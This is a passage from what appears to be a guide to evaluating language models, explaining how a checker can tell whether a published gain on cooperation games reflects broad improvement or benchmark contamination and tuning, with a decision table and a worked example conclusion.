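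A developer can also test checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. A gain that first appears after training on social dilemmas is probably due to tuning. Finding no sign of contamination in the final model is weaker evidence that there was none. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found, in small models trained on mathematics, that more training on fresh data dilutes contamination and that fine-tuning can overwrite memorized problems. A final model may therefore show little trace of games that affected an earlier checkpoint.

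The strongest evidence would come from pairs of models that differ only in whether their training data included the games. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used similar pairs to study ability tests. They also propose that developers insert some test items into the training data a known number of times, then use those items to estimate which others a model has memorized. As few as ten inserted items were enough to calibrate their simpler methods.

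Wei and colleagues warn against simply dropping the memorized items, because the score will still be wrong if those items were harder than the rest. In a cooperation test, the most famous games might also have the strongest temptation to defect. Dropping them would leave the games with weaker temptation and make the model look more cooperative than it is.

Outsiders can't create twins of a proprietary model, so they depend on the developer's training records.

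### What the checker can conclude

The table applies when the gain on published games is clear. A gain is "clearly smaller" if the 95 percent interval for its difference from the gain on published games excludes zero. It is "similar" if the 90 percent interval for that difference lies entirely within 10 points of zero, a margin the checker should set before testing. Any other result is undecided.

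| Fresh games | Realistic tasks | What the evidence supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar gain | Similar gain | The improvement is probably broad | Behavior after release |
| Similar gain | Clearly smaller gain | The model improved more in games than in work | Whether the tasks respond to an instruction to cooperate |
| Clearly smaller gain | Similar gain | Behavior at work probably improved | Whether the fresh games are insensitive |
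| Clearly smaller gain | Clearly smaller gain | The published gain overstates the wider improvement | Training records, reference models and the number of versions tried |
| Undecided on either measure | Undecided on either measure | No firm conclusion about that measure | More games or tasks, before more runs |

The invented case belongs in the fourth row. The checker has no grounds to write that the developer cheated or that the new model is no more cooperative in use. A defensible conclusion would be:

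Cooperation rose by 29 points on the 20 published games and by 12 points on 20 fresh games. The 17-point difference (95 percent interval 8 to 26) suggests that much of the published gain is specific to those games. On 200 realistic tasks, cooperation rose by 3 points (−3 to 9), which is consistent with no change or a modest gain, but not with one as large as published. These results do not show whether contamination, tuning or the choice of version caused the difference.
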